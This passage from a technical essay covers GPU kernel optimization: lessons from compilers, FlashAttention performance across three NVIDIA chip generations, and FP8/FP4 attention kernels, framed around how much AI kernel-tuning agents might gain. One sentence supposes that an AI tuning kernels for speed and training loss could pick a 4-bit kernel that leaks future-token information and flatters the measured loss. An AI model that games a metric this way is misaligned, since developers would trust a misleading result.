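Optimization also changed the code that people were willing to write. John Regehr made this argument in *Compiler Optimizations are Awesome*, a reply to the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein's talk *The death of optimizing compilers* (2015). Bernstein had argued that faster computers lead people to process more data, so a small part of each program takes up more and more of the running time. Experts can beat the compiler on that part, he said, and the speed of the rest hardly matters. Regehr answered that most future software would be written in higher-level languages than C and C++, which let programmers use convenient abstractions and rely on the optimizer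 to remove them. Programmers who can tune code by hand are also scarce and expensive, so a compiler that speeds up everything by half leaves them much less to do.

In the Racket test, newer language features made the Mandelbrot program another 4.6 times as fast. The 15.7 figure leaves this out because it comes from code that the 2004 version could also run. samth credits Regehr with the point that most compiler work goes into making new code fast, with old code a lesser concern. On Regehr's account, optimization was already a large source of the productivity that Proebsting wanted researchers to pursue instead. Tests on existing AI kernels would likewise leave out the benefit of model designs that researchers adopt only because fast kernels for them have become easy to produce.

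### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

In early results, AI agents that tune kernels, like compilers, gain the most on code that nobody has tuned. Ertl found this pattern with GCC. Among kernels, Jaber and Jaber achieved a fivefold speedup for RMSNorm, while NVIDIA's matrix multiplication left only a small margin for improvement. If agents continue to follow the compiler record, their gains on a fixed set of kernels should be large at first and then fall to a few percent a year or less.

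Unlike compiler writers, kernel writers usually know roughly how much room they have left, because the roofline gives them at least an estimate. *What challenges and trade offs do optimising compilers face* points out that compiler writers rarely know the fastest possible version of a program. Small yearly gains could therefore mean that compilers are near the limit or that they are stuck well below it. Exhaustive searches over machine instructions suggest that further gains exist, though these searches are practical only for very small pieces of code.

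Agents also work under looser rules. A compiler must preserve the meaning of every program it compiles, for every input. For example, it can't replace a slow bubble sort with a faster merge sort, even if it recognizes the bubble sort. The programmer may have chosen bubble sort because it needs almost no extra memory, and the code wouldn't show that. In floating-point arithmetic, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), so C compilers normally keep the order the programmer wrote.

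An agent optimizing a single kernel can drop many of these precautions. It can write code that works for only one matrix size on one chip, and it can add numbers in a different order or at lower precision if the result stays within the developers' tolerance. It can also change the algorithm, as the language models did when they replaced a full matrix multiplication with a scaling of each row.

Bernstein's own work shows how much this freedom can improve speed. He designed the cipher ChaCha20 around the strengths of modern processors. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that he quotes, found that encryption based on it ran three times as fast on mobile devices as a standard alternative. The two ciphers produce different output, so no compiler could have made that switch. A person had to decide that websites could accept a different cipher as long as it was secure.

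Ertl measured something similar without changing what the program computes. In a comment on Regehr's post, he described taking an example from a 1982 book on writing efficient programs and applying the book's changes to the source code by hand. He compiled both versions with GCC's 2015 release at its highest standard optimization level, and the rewritten one ran 2.7 times as fast as the original. He and others then doubled that speed by writing assembly language, for a total speedup of about 5.4 times. This was one small program, but it suggests that decades of compiler progress left large gains available to anyone free to rewrite the code.

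Agents also have more time than compilers. Most programmers expect a compiler to finish within seconds, and probably wouldn't wait ten times as long for code that runs 5 percent faster. A compiler therefore has to predict which changes will help, usually without running the program. An agent can spend a night timing hundreds of versions of one kernel, which is worthwhile when thousands of chips will run that kernel for months.

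These advantages could give agents a larger total gain than compilers achieved, but they don't by themselves make the gain recur, because each reformulation still raises performance only once. Specialization creates more repeat work, since a kernel written for one matrix size on one chip may lose its advantage when either changes. By contrast, a new compiler optimization improves every program it helps the next time developers compile that program. People also test compilers far more widely than they can test any single specialized kernel, so an agent's developers have to recheck correctness each time the agent rewrites a kernel.

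## Attention kernels across successive GPU generations

The FlashAttention kernels show how much speed specialized code can lose on a new chip and how much of it a rewrite can recover. Tri Dao, a computer scientist at Princeton, and changing groups of coauthors have tuned them for three successive generations of NVIDIA's data-center GPUs, the A100, H100 and B200. Every version computes attention, so the series offers a rare chance to follow one operation across chips.

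### Three chips and three kernels

The original FlashAttention gained its speed mainly by moving less data, and it left much of the A100's arithmetic capacity unused. It reached at most 124 TFLOPS on that chip, about 40 percent of the peak, according to Stanford CRFM's 2023 announcement of *FlashAttention-2*. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) raised this to 230 TFLOPS on the same chip by spreading the work over more processing units, reducing the traffic between groups of threads, and cutting arithmetic other than matrix multiplication, which the A100 does at only a sixteenth of the speed of matrix multiplication.

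The H100 has 3.2 times the A100's peak rate, but FlashAttention-2 ran only about 1.6 times as fast on it. Dao measured it at up to 335 TFLOPS for the forward and backward passes together. (The forward pass computes attention's output, and the backward pass computes the gradients needed for training.) In *FlashAttention-3*, Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues measured it at up to 364 TFLOPS for the forward pass alone. Their kernel, written for the H100, reached 740 TFLOPS in the 2024 preprint and 840 in the later conference paper. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues reported 1,613 TFLOPS on the B200 in *FlashAttention-4* (2026).

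| Kernel | Published | Chip | Peak rate (TFLOPS) | Best rate (TFLOPS) | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 | July 2023 | A100 | 312 | 230 | 73% |
| FlashAttention-2, unchanged | July 2023 | H100 | 989 | 335–364 | 34–37% |
| FlashAttention-3, preprint | July 2024 | H100 | 989 | 740 | 75% |
| FlashAttention-3, conference paper | 2024 | H100 | 989 | 840 | 85% |
| FlashAttention-4 | March 2026 | B200 | 2,250 | 1,613 | 71% |

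The 85 percent figure is not quite comparable with the others because it depends on the head dimension, which is the length of the vectors that each of attention's parallel heads works with. Shah and colleagues reached 840 TFLOPS, or 85 percent, with a head dimension of 256. With a head dimension of 128, which was used for the B200 figure, they reached 760 TFLOPS, or 77 percent.

FlashAttention-2 was less efficient on the H100 than on the A100 for two reasons. It used the A100's matrix instruction, which can reach only about two-thirds of the H100's peak throughput, according to a blog post also titled *FlashAttention-3*. It also did much of its work one step at a time, although the H100 can load data and multiply matrices in the background while other threads do other work.

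FlashAttention-3 uses the new instruction and splits the threads into groups that take turns, so one group computes its softmax while another keeps the Tensor Cores busy. Shah and colleagues measured the effect of the overlap by removing parts of it. The full kernel ran at 661 TFLOPS, and removing one part or the other reduced that to 570 or 582. FlashAttention-2 ran at 358 at a similar text length. Most of the recovery therefore seems to have come from using the H100's own instructions, with each kind of overlap adding perhaps 15 percent to the speed.

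The next move, from the H100 to the B200, was more disruptive. FlashAttention-3 does not run on the B200 because Blackwell chips lack the H100's matrix instructions. A developer with a new B200 could fall back on FlashAttention-2 or on a version in Triton, a Python-based language for writing GPU kernels. FlashAttention-4 was 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton version that already used Blackwell instructions, so that Triton version reached roughly a third of the chip's peak or less.

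### How long the tuning took

Shah and colleagues date the A100's generation to 2020, and NVIDIA published its architecture documents for the H100 and Blackwell in 2022 and 2024. Counting from those years, a well-tuned FlashAttention took about three years to arrive on the A100 and about two on each of the later chips. Customers received the chips some time after the documents came out, so the lag from availability was shorter. The A100's three years also include the wait for the original FlashAttention, which appeared in 2022.

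For the B200, the lag depends on which release counts. The blog post *FlashAttention-4* reports that the developers first released code eight months before the post. If the post came out with the paper in March 2026, the first release was around July 2025, about a year after NVIDIA's Blackwell document.

These lags are close to the two-year interval between chips, and the fall to about 35 percent utilization matches the starting value in the lag model. In that model, having the tuned kernel on the first day yields a 36 percent gain if final utilization is 75 percent and the lag is two years.

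Few companies had to wait that long for decent attention code, however, because NVIDIA tunes its own library, cuDNN. On the H100, Shah and colleagues measured cuDNN at 681 TFLOPS on texts of 16,000 tokens, compared with 760 for FlashAttention-3, but cuDNN was faster on texts of 512 tokens. On the B200, FlashAttention-4 was 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN 9.13, so cuDNN was probably at 55 to 65 percent of the peak. Newer versions of cuDNN run about as fast as FlashAttention-4, partly because Zadouri and colleagues helped NVIDIA adopt their techniques.

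A company that used cuDNN therefore had much less to gain from faster tuning. If its attention kernel started at 60 percent utilization and took two years to reach 71 percent, removing the lag would add only 8 percent. This assumes that cuDNN reached 60 percent from the start, which is generous to NVIDIA. A new chip can thus reopen a twofold gap for one user and a gap of 10 to 30 percent for another.

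Better tools may also shorten the lag without any AI. The forward kernel takes 55 seconds to compile in FlashAttention-3, which is written in C++, and 2.5 seconds in FlashAttention-4, which is written in a Python-based language. A 55-second compile would use up most of a 90-second tuning round like those in Jaber and Jaber's system.

### Counting cycles on one tile

Besides needing new instructions, the B200 changed which part of attention takes the most time. Zadouri and colleagues show how with a short calculation.

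Take a tile in which 128 tokens attend to 128 others, with a head dimension of 128. In the formulas below, M and N are the two token counts and d is the head dimension. Attention multiplies matrices twice, once to get the scores and once to apply them, and each multiplication takes 2MNd operations. One processing unit of the B200 does 8,192 of these operations per clock cycle:

> matrix arithmetic: 4MNd / 8,192 = 1,024 cycles

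Softmax needs one exponential for each pair of tokens, and a special circuit computes 16 of them per cycle:

> exponentials: MN / 16 = 1,024 cycles

The Tensor Cores also have to read their inputs from shared memory, the fast memory inside each processing unit. For this tile, they read three 128 × 128 blocks of two-byte numbers, or 98,304 bytes, at 128 bytes per cycle:

> shared memory: 98,304 / 128 = 768 cycles

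On the H100, each processing unit takes 2,048 cycles for the matrix arithmetic and 1,024 for the exponentials, so a kernel can compute the exponentials during the multiplications with time to spare. Each B200 unit multiplies matrices twice as fast but computes exponentials no faster, so both take 1,024 cycles. Zadouri and colleagues call this asymmetric hardware scaling. Chip designers devote most of their limited power and silicon area to the matrix units because those matter most.

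The B300, a later Blackwell chip, computes 32 exponentials per cycle. If everything else stays the same, the time spent on exponentials drops to 512 cycles, and matrix arithmetic is the clear limit again.

| Per tile | H100 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix arithmetic (cycles) | 2,048 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Exponentials (cycles) | 1,024 | 1,024 | 512 |
| Highest utilization without overlap | 67% | 50% | 67% |

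The last row shows utilization for a kernel that does its multiplications and exponentials strictly in turn. Even with perfect instructions, its utilization would fall from 67 percent on the H100 to 50 percent on the B200. A kernel that overlaps the two better loses less, but on the B200 the circuits for both operations need to be busy nearly all the time, so any small delay slows the kernel.

The head dimension matters so much because the matrix arithmetic grows with it and the number of exponentials doesn't. On the H100, the ratio of matrix time to exponential time is 4 to 1 at a head dimension of 256, 2 to 1 at 128, and 1 to 1 at 64. FlashAttention-3's best forward rates at those dimensions are 85, 77 and 57 percent of the peak. On the B200, the exponentials would take twice as long as the multiplications at a head dimension of 64, which limits utilization to 50 percent unless another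 circuit computes some of the exponentials. Choosing a small head dimension when designing a model therefore limits how close its attention kernel can get to the peak.

The backward pass has a different bottleneck, shared-memory traffic, which takes 3,328 cycles per tile. That is 30 percent more than the 2,560 cycles needed for the five matrix multiplications. Zadouri and colleagues write in their introduction that exponentials and shared memory take 25 to 60 percent longer than the matrix arithmetic. Their cycle counts support this for the backward pass, but the two are tied in the forward pass.

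### How FlashAttention-4 adapts

Zadouri and colleagues made four main changes, two to the arithmetic and two to the use of Blackwell's hardware.

The kernel computes some exponentials on the ordinary multiply-and-add circuits, which would otherwise be mostly idle. It splits the exponent into a whole number and a fraction. For 2^2.5, it gets 2² = 4 by changing a few bits and uses a cubic polynomial to get about 1.4141 for 2^0.5. The product is 5.6564, compared with a true value of 5.6569. The polynomial's largest relative error is about 600 times that of the special circuit used for the other exponentials, but the kernel then rounds the result to BF16, which adds a much larger error than the polynomial does.

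The polynomial takes longer and needs more registers (the small storage attached to each thread), so the kernel uses it for only 10 to 25 percent of the exponentials. At 25 percent, the special circuit's work falls from 1,024 cycles to 768, below the Tensor Cores' 1,024.

**Conditional rescaling.** Exponentials of large scores can overflow, so FlashAttention subtracts the largest score so far in each row. When a later tile contains a larger score, the kernel has to multiply everything it has accumulated by a correction factor. The subtracted value doesn't have to be the exact maximum, because it cancels when softmax divides by the total. FlashAttention-4 therefore keeps the old maximum until the correction factor would exceed 256, which lets it skip most of the multiplications.

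On the H100, the Tensor Cores write their results to registers, which quickly run out. The B200 adds 256 KB of separate memory for these results, called tensor memory, to each processing unit. FlashAttention-4 uses it to work on larger tiles, keep more multiplications in progress and assign rescaling to a separate group of threads.

A thread block is a set of threads that runs on one processing unit. On the B200, two blocks can carry out one matrix multiplication together, each loading only half of one input. In the backward pass, this pairing cuts shared-memory time from 3,328 cycles to 2,688, only 5 percent more than the matrix arithmetic takes. It also halves the number of slow updates to a result that many blocks share.

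The first two changes are reformulations that could have worked on the H100, but engineers had much less reason to look for them while the exponentials took half as long as the multiplications. At least in this case, the new chip gave engineers a reason to find new algorithms as well as to port the old ones.

### What was still left

All of these kernels left room for improvement on their chips. FlashAttention-3's best rate rose by 14 percent between the preprint and the conference paper. The work on FlashAttention-4 produced another improvement. Language models use causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so tiles late in the text take longer than early ones. Starting the longest tiles first, a decades-old idea that doesn't depend on the chip, reduces idle time at the end. Zadouri and colleagues tested this on an H200, a chip of the H100's generation,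 and gained 4 to 8 percent with ordinary attention and 7 to 14 percent with a variant in which heads share data.

The September 2026 kernel by Stashuk and colleagues, with the 7.3 percent average gain mentioned earlier, is the best evidence of how much performance FlashAttention-4 left unused on the B200. They wrote it in TLX, an extension of Triton that gives programmers closer control of the hardware. FlashAttention-4 rescales less often, but their kernel for dense attention (without the causal restriction) fixes the constant in advance and never rescales. It also replaces every exponential with a fast approximation, while FlashAttention-4 replaces at most a quarter.

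| Setting | Change in speed over FlashAttention-4 |
|---|---|
| Dense, forward | +13.0% |
| Dense, backward | +10.4% |
| Causal, forward | −1.5% |
| Causal, backward | +8.0% |
| All 24 cases | +7.3% |

Each setting covers six text lengths, and the TLX kernel was slower in six of the 24 cases, five of them causal forward passes. The overall gain for causal attention, which most language models use, was only 3.1 percent.

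Some of the dense gain also comes from using less accurate exponentials, which are 4 to 7 percent too high. Most of that error cancels when softmax divides by the total, but the largest relative error in one of the dense gradients was 1.5 percent, about six times that of FlashAttention-4. Both kernels passed the same accuracy check, which used random inputs. It is not known whether the difference matters in a long training run.

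The forward-pass gain nearly disappeared on the next chip. Stashuk and colleagues tested their kernel on the GB300, which has the B300's faster exponential circuit. The forward-pass speedup over FlashAttention-4, derived from their combined ratios, was about 0.1 percent across both kinds of attention. The tests used only two text lengths and a different mix of models, but the result fits the cycle count, since a workaround for slow exponentials gains little once the hardware computes them faster.

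Software may have nearly run out of room to speed up dense forward attention on the B200. When Stashuk and colleagues profiled the TLX kernel, the Tensor Cores were busy for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so removing all the idle cycles would make it only 3.7 percent faster. The kernel's best rate on a similar job, 1,787 TFLOPS or 79 percent of the peak, would suggest a larger possible gain of 26 percent.

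The two figures can both be right because utilization also depends on clock speed. The B200's peak rate is calculated at about 1,850 MHz, and the chip slows down when it reaches its power limit. If the Tensor Cores were as busy in the fastest test as in the profile, the chip was running at about 82 percent of that speed. Power seems to matter a lot, since FlashAttention-4 averaged 1,508 TFLOPS in dense forward tests at 1,000 watts and 988 in a different set of tests capped at 750 watts. A kernel that used less energy per operation might raise the clock speed, but better scheduling alone would not. Headroom calculated from the advertised peak can therefore be several times the real headroom.

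### Chips or kernels

From FlashAttention-2 on the A100 to FlashAttention-4 on the B200, the best attention speed rose 7.0-fold, while the chips' peak rate rose 7.2-fold. Utilization ended slightly below where it started, so by this measure the chips supplied the entire rise. From the original FlashAttention to the TLX kernel, speed rose 14.4-fold, with a factor of 7.2 from the chips and 2.0 from better utilization. Nearly all of that doubling in utilization happened on the A100, between 2022 and July 2023.

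The share of peak reached in the backward pass is even steadier. FlashAttention-2 reached 63 percent on the A100, FlashAttention-3 reached 62 percent on the H100, and FlashAttention-4 reached 62 percent on the B200 in Stashuk and colleagues' tests. These results differ by only about a percentage point, although the three chips have quite different bottlenecks. This is consistent with a one-off gain that has to be recovered on each new chip, and it gives no sign that tuned kernels are getting steadily closer to the peak.

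Someone who expects recurring gains could fairly object that much of the H100's extra speed required new code. FlashAttention-2 achieved only half of the increase in peak rate, and FlashAttention-3 could not use a B200 at all. Each new chip needed another rewrite, which improved performance by a factor of about two or more over the old code but did not raise utilization above the previous year's level. As in the lag model, whether the gain recurs depends on the baseline.

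Developers tend to publish a kernel once it beats NVIDIA's library, so the steady utilization could also partly reflect similar competition each time. The published rates are best cases too. Over all 24 of Stashuk and colleagues' test cases, FlashAttention-4 averaged 53 percent of the peak and the TLX kernel 57 percent. Short texts and causal attention still leave considerably more of the peak unused than the headline figures suggest, though the cycle counts don't show how much of it a kernel could use.

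Attention also accounts for only part of training time. In Dao's tests, replacing the original FlashAttention with a kernel about twice as fast sped up the training of a 1.3-billion-parameter model by 29 percent on texts of 8,000 tokens, but by only 4 percent on texts of 2,000. Amdahl's law implies that attention took up about 45 percent of the running time in the first case and 7 percent in the second. A trend toward longer texts therefore makes the same kernel work more valuable, even on the same chip.

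A new number format can also change the balance between matrix multiplication and exponentials on an existing chip. In FP8, the H100 multiplies matrices twice as fast as in BF16 but computes exponentials no faster. For the tile above, the two operations would then take equal time, 1,024 cycles each, as they do in 16-bit attention on the B200.

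## New kernel work for FP8 and FP4 number formats

Halving the bits per value raises both the compute and memory limits in the roofline model. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers need less silicon and energy, so more of them fit on a chip. The B200's peak compute rate doubles from BF16 to FP8 and again from FP8 to FP4. The memory limit rises because the same bandwidth carries more values per second.

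Using 4-bit inputs cuts the minimum arithmetic time for multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices from 61 microseconds to 15. The time spent moving data falls from 13 microseconds to about 7, assuming the kernel still writes its result in BF16. A layer that handles one token at a time spends nearly all its time reading weights, so it benefits mainly from their smaller size.

Existing BF16 kernels don't benefit from the B200's 4-bit circuits because they don't use them. A kernel that uses them has to perform several tasks that a BF16 kernel doesn't.

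### How FP8, MXFP4 and NVFP4 store numbers

FP8 has two common variants. E4M3 has four exponent bits and three fraction bits, and its largest value is 448. E5M2 moves one bit from the fraction to the exponent, which gives it more range and less precision. The range can matter a lot in training. In a failing training run that Hu (2026) examined in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4*, E4M3 rounded about 97 percent of one gradient's values to zero, while E5M2 rounded about 14 percent.

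FP4 has only 15 values: zero and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Most tensors contain numbers well outside this range, so FP4 formats use block scaling, in which a small group of numbers shares one scale factor. The chip multiplies each stored value by its group's scale factor to recover the number.

MXFP4 is one of the formats in the *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (2023) of the Open Compute Project, an industry group. According to *Microscaling Data Formats* (2023), each block of 32 values shares an 8-bit power-of-two scale, so each value takes an average of 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* describes NVFP4, in which 16 values share an 8-bit E4M3 scale, for an average of 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits per value. NVFP4 also has one 32-bit scale for the whole tensor, which adds almost nothing to the size.

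Suppose the largest value in a block is 9. The reference rule for MXFP4 takes the largest power of two no greater than 9, which is 8, and divides it by 4, the largest power of two that FP4 can store, to get a scale of 2. Dividing 9 by 2 gives 4.5, which rounds to 4, the nearest FP4 value. Multiplying 4 by the scale then gives 8 instead of 9. NVFP4 can use a scale of 9/6 = 1.5, which E4M3 represents exactly, so the value is stored as 6 and multiplying by the scale gives 9.

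The other values in the block may be less accurate in NVFP4. MXFP4 stores a 4 as 2 and returns exactly 4, while NVFP4 divides the 4 by 1.5, rounds the resulting 2.67 to 3, and returns 4.5. On average, though, NVFP4's finer scales and smaller blocks make it more accurate. When Hu stored softmax's probabilities in each format, using random inputs, the error in attention's output was about 11 percent with NVFP4 and 15 percent with MXFP4.

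That NVFP4 result depended on an extra scale factor for the whole tensor. With 4,096 tokens, a typical probability is around 1/4,096, so the scale for its block is too small for E4M3 to represent. Without the extra factor, 99.6 percent of the block scales became zero, and so did nearly all the probabilities.

### What a low-precision kernel has to add

Before multiplying, the kernel finds the largest absolute value in each block, uses it to compute a scale, divides the block's values by that scale, then rounds and packs the results. Developers can do this in advance for a finished model's weights, but activations change with every input, so they have to be quantized at run time.

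Quantizing in a separate kernel means reading and writing the data again. In *FLAMIA*, Velikonivtsev, Koltakov and Kuznedelev (2026) fused the quantization steps of their attention kernels for training, which cut MXFP8 preprocessing from 789 microseconds to 261. With fusion, the whole attention call took 890 microseconds, of which 629 were spent outside preprocessing, so unfused preprocessing would have taken longer than the rest of the call.

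A separate conversion step can also cancel a kernel's speedup. In tests reported in *MpFA*, an FP8 kernel from FlashInfer, a library for serving language models, was 12 percent faster than BF16 FlashAttention-4. But the model took 4 to 10 percent longer to produce its first token, because the system converted the stored keys and values to FP8 in a separate step.

The matrix unit also requires the scales in a fixed layout. On the B200, FP4 scales have to be in tensor memory, which FlashAttention-4 already fills with scores and outputs. The MpFA kernel works on two groups of queries in turn and stores one group's scales in the other group's score area during a short interval when that area is free.

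Kernels usually add up low-precision products in 32-bit numbers, because rounding every partial sum to a few bits would make the result too inaccurate. Velikonivtsev and colleagues accumulated one gradient in 16 bits, which halved the traffic for its partial sums and made the backward pass about 24 percent faster. A fixed scale factor from an earlier kernel caused overflow in their tests, so their kernel computes the factor from the data.

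In training, the kernel also generally needs a second quantized copy of the same values. The matrix unit sums a block of products before applying the block's scale, so values that share a scale must be summed together. It sums over the head dimension to compute attention scores but over tokens to compute the gradient for the keys, and a block that runs along one axis can't be used for a sum along the other.

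Attention's backward pass involves six such tensors. In the all-4-bit version by Velikonivtsev and colleagues, quantizing six copies took about half of the backward time. That version ran at 571 TFLOPS, compared with 1,015 for BF16 and 1,329 for their mixed version, which keeps most tensors in 8 bits. The mixed version shares one power-of-two scale across 32 tokens and the whole head dimension, so the same copy works along both axes.

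Shared scales can leak information about later tokens, which a language model must not have access to in training. A large value in a later token can raise the scale of its block and change how earlier values round. Velikonivtsev and colleagues trained small models using a 4-bit kernel with this leak. The models' loss was 0.81 to 0.83 when measured with that kernel, better than the 0.85 of a BF16 model. With exact attention, their loss was 0.89 to 0.94, worse than the 0.86 of a low-precision model trained without the leak. An AI system that tuned kernels for speed and training loss might well have chosen the leaking one.

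### Speedups and accuracy on Blackwell

The main results from three 2026 papers differ in what they time and in their baselines.

| Source | What the test timed | Baseline | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MpFA* | Attention over prompts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens | FlashAttention-4, BF16 | 1.31–1.33 |
| *MpFA* | The same | FlashInfer, FP8 | 1.15–1.17 |
| Velikonivtsev and colleagues | Attention in training, both passes, including quantization | Fastest of several kernels in each case | 1.10–1.40 |
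| Hu | Forward attention, excluding quantization of the inputs | BF16 kernel from a FlashAttention-4 code base | up to 2.13 |
| Hu | Complete training step of an 8-billion-parameter model | FlashAttention-4, BF16 | 1.09–1.14 |

The MpFA kernel computes the scores in NVFP4 and multiplies the probabilities by the values in FP8. On five benchmarks and two models, it lost between 0.1 and 4.9 percentage points of accuracy compared with BF16, with the largest losses on questions about long texts. The FP8 baseline lost at most half a point.

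Without a correction for unusually large values, the MpFA kernel would have lost up to 10.8 points. Earlier kernels made such corrections during softmax, which would have taken 19 to 23 percent of MpFA's running time. MpFA instead makes them with a small extra matrix multiplication on the Tensor Cores, which takes about 2 percent.

Velikonivtsev and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The final training loss was 2.392 with BF16 attention, 2.397 with MXFP8 and 2.406 with the mix of NVFP4 and FP8. Average scores on five tasks were 58.3, 57.4 and 58.1 percent, respectively. Differences this small could be noise, so 8-bit attention seems to do little harm to model quality at this scale.

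The results for 4-bit training are worse. Every training run in which Hu used MXFP4 for the probabilities and values diverged. In one, the loss rose from 7 to 16 within 25 updates. With FP8 for those two tensors, a run on 64 GPUs stayed stable over 100 billion tokens and processed about 11 percent more tokens per second than BF16, but its final validation loss was 2.395, compared with 2.305 for BF16. Loss falls slowly late in training, so the BF16 run may have reached 2.395 long before it finished, and the faster steps may not have saved any time. The low-precision run also used NVFP4 in the layers around attention, so attention may not have caused the whole gap in loss.

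### Why fourfold matrix speed yields so much less

On the B200, each of attention's two matrix multiplications takes 512 cycles per tile in BF16, 256 in FP8 and 128 in NVFP4. *MpFA* compared the speedups expected from these cycle counts with those measured on texts of 64,000 tokens.

| Format for scores and for values | Speedup of matrix arithmetic | Measured speedup of the kernel |
|---|---|---|
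| NVFP4 and NVFP4 | 4.00 | 0.87 |
| NVFP4 and FP8 | 2.67 | 1.38 |
| NVFP4 and BF16 | 1.60 | 1.11 |

NVFP4 and FP8 cut the time for matrix multiplication from 1,024 cycles to 384, but the time for the whole tile only from 1,707 to 1,235. Softmax's exponentials take 417 cycles, more than the two multiplications together, even though the kernel, like FlashAttention-4, already computes some exponentials on the ordinary circuits. Amdahl's law would give a speedup of 1.6 if the rest of the work took as long as before. The measured speedup is only 1.38, probably because shorter multiplications overlap with less of the other work. Even if the multiplications took no time, the remaining 683 cycles would limit the speedup to 2.5.

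The FP4 version has the fastest arithmetic but runs slower than BF16. Softmax leaves its probabilities in tensor memory, but the FP4 instruction needs them in shared memory, with a scale for every 16 values. The kernel has to compute those scales and move the data even though softmax is already the bottleneck. The FP8 version can read the probabilities directly from tensor memory. It also needs no block scales, since every probability is between 0 and 1 and the kernel can multiply them all by 448.

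Hu got past this bottleneck by computing the probabilities less accurately. The kernel rounds each probability to one of eight values anyway, so it replaces most or all of the exponentials with a linear formula that needs one multiply-add. This makes all-FP4 forward attention about twice as fast as BF16. The output differs from BF16's by about 34 percent on random inputs, but scores fell by at most 1.5 percentage points on the image and text tasks tested.

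The fastest of these tests reached 2,998 TFLOPS, about a third of the B200's FP4 peak. FlashAttention-4 reaches 71 percent of the BF16 peak, so the narrower format roughly doubled the speed while halving utilization. Reaching the FP4 peak would require another threefold speedup. Much of that is probably unattainable on this chip, because skipping nearly all the work of computing probabilities would have made Hu's kernel only about 5 percent faster. A larger obstacle is tensor memory, which has no room for the next set of scores until the kernel has used the current probabilities.

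Attention is an awkward case because softmax computes exponentials between its matrix multiplications. Ordinary matrix multiplications don't have this step, so they should come closer to the peak ratio. They also need new kernels, and the benchmark by Lin and colleagues includes 18 FP8 and 15 NVFP4 problems, among them projections and mixture-of-experts layers.

### What the format adds and what the kernel adds

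Comparing two kernels that do the same job on the same chip gives a rough idea of how much of a speedup comes from the kernel. Hu compared two all-FP4 attention kernels on a GB200, whose GPU is of the same generation as the B200, at the sizes used by two video-generation models. The older kernel ran at 0.83 and 0.98 times the speed of BF16, and the new one at 1.75 and 2.09 times. Both had the same fourfold increase in matrix speed available, but the older kernel gained nothing from it. The new kernel's videos differed more from the BF16 results, so part of its speed advantage came from giving up accuracy.

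FP8 attention shows a similar gap. In B200 training tests by Velikonivtsev and colleagues, NVIDIA's FP8 kernel was slower than BF16 FlashAttention-4 in five of nine cases, even though FP8 has twice the peak matrix rate of BF16. The group's own MXFP8 kernel was about 1.2 times as fast as BF16 FlashAttention-4 in seven of the nine cases.

Some of the largest speedups have little to do with number formats. The 1.40 speedup in the table comes from a batch with one long document and 224 short ones, where better scheduling helps a lot. When all the documents were the same length, the speedup was 1.10 to 1.18 on the B200.

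*MpFA* also reports 2.81 times the output of BF16 FlashAttention-4 when a complete system generates text. That baseline could not divide one long text among the chip's processing units, because the feature did not work with the serving software. In a test of the kernels alone with the feature switched on, the speedup averaged 2.08 times and fell to 1.14 times at 128,000 tokens. The complete system produced only 6 percent more output than it did with FlashInfer's FP8 kernel.

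The format itself reduces memory use. In BF16, a key and a value together take four bytes. The MpFA kernel stores the key in 0.5625 bytes and the value in one, so the same memory holds 2.56 times as much text. Any kernel that could read this format would save the same amount.

### How often the gain can recur

New formats create the same kind of lag as new chips. NVIDIA published its Blackwell architecture document in 2024, but *MpFA*, written in 2026, still describes efficient FP4 attention without retraining as unavailable on Blackwell's data-center chips. Hu, the paper's only author, used AI tools to write code and run experiments but gives no estimate of the time saved.

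A new chip can need kernel changes even when its number formats stay the same. The B300's exponential circuits are twice as fast, and Velikonivtsev and colleagues gained 17 to 33 percent in one FP8 configuration by no longer computing exponentials on the ordinary circuits. Hu's kernel was built for 152 processing units, but the B300 in the tests had 148, so a few jobs ran in a second round. Recompiling the kernel for 148 units made it 33 percent faster. An automated system could find fixes like these quickly, but they restore speed that the kernel should have had on that chip anyway.

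The bigger gains come from halving the number of bits, which has happened only twice since the A100. BF16 was the narrowest floating-point format that the A100's matrix units supported, and the B200's FP4 peak is 29 times the A100's BF16 peak. The two halvings account for a factor of 4, and all other hardware improvements for a factor of 7.2. Over the four years between the two designs, peak throughput grew about 132 percent a year with the narrower formats and would have grown about 64 percent a year without them. Each halving is a one-time increase, but two in quick succession look much like faster growth.

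Formats can be halved at most twice more, from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1, which would raise the peak rate by another factor of 4 if the pattern held. Scales would also take up a larger share of the space. With an 8-bit scale for every 16 values, a 2-bit format would need 2.5 bits per value, compared with 4.5 for NVFP4, making it only 1.8 times as compact.

Accuracy may prevent even the next halving, from 4 bits to 2. A 2-bit format has at most four values, while the format used in the training runs that diverged had 15. None of the three papers tests a format below 4 bits, and the two on training keep much of attention in FP8, so even the move from 8 bits to 4 is incomplete for training. Inference is less sensitive to low precision, so narrower formats may be possible there first.

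Formats can also change without getting narrower. Hu suggests keeping 4-bit values but giving their scales more range, an approach that has made FP4 training stable in separate work. This would need efficient hardware support and new kernels. It could bring 4-bit speed to parts of training that now need FP8, but it would not raise peak FP4 speed.

Chip designers can raise the peak FP4 rate by adding more 4-bit circuits. Rubin's preliminary FP4 peak is 3.9 times the B200's, while its BF16 peak is 1.8 times as high. Switching from BF16 to FP4 would therefore raise the peak rate 8.75-fold on Rubin, compared with fourfold on the B200. Attention kernels could use little of that increase unless softmax became faster or the kernels did less softmax computation.

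## Changing the algorithm to raise the ceiling

The roofline limit applies to a particular algorithm, and a different algorithm that computes the same result may have a higher limit, as in the diagonal-matrix task mentioned earlier. The best-documented example is attention, where the reformulation behind the original FlashAttention raises the limit more than fourfold on a B200.

### Attention before and after fusion

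For a text of N tokens, an attention head of dimension d takes three N × d matrices as input, called queries, keys and values. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes standard attention in three steps. The first step multiplies the queries by the keys and writes an N × N matrix of scores to memory. The second reads the scores back, applies softmax and writes an N × N matrix of weights. The third reads the weights back, multiplies them by the values and writes the output.

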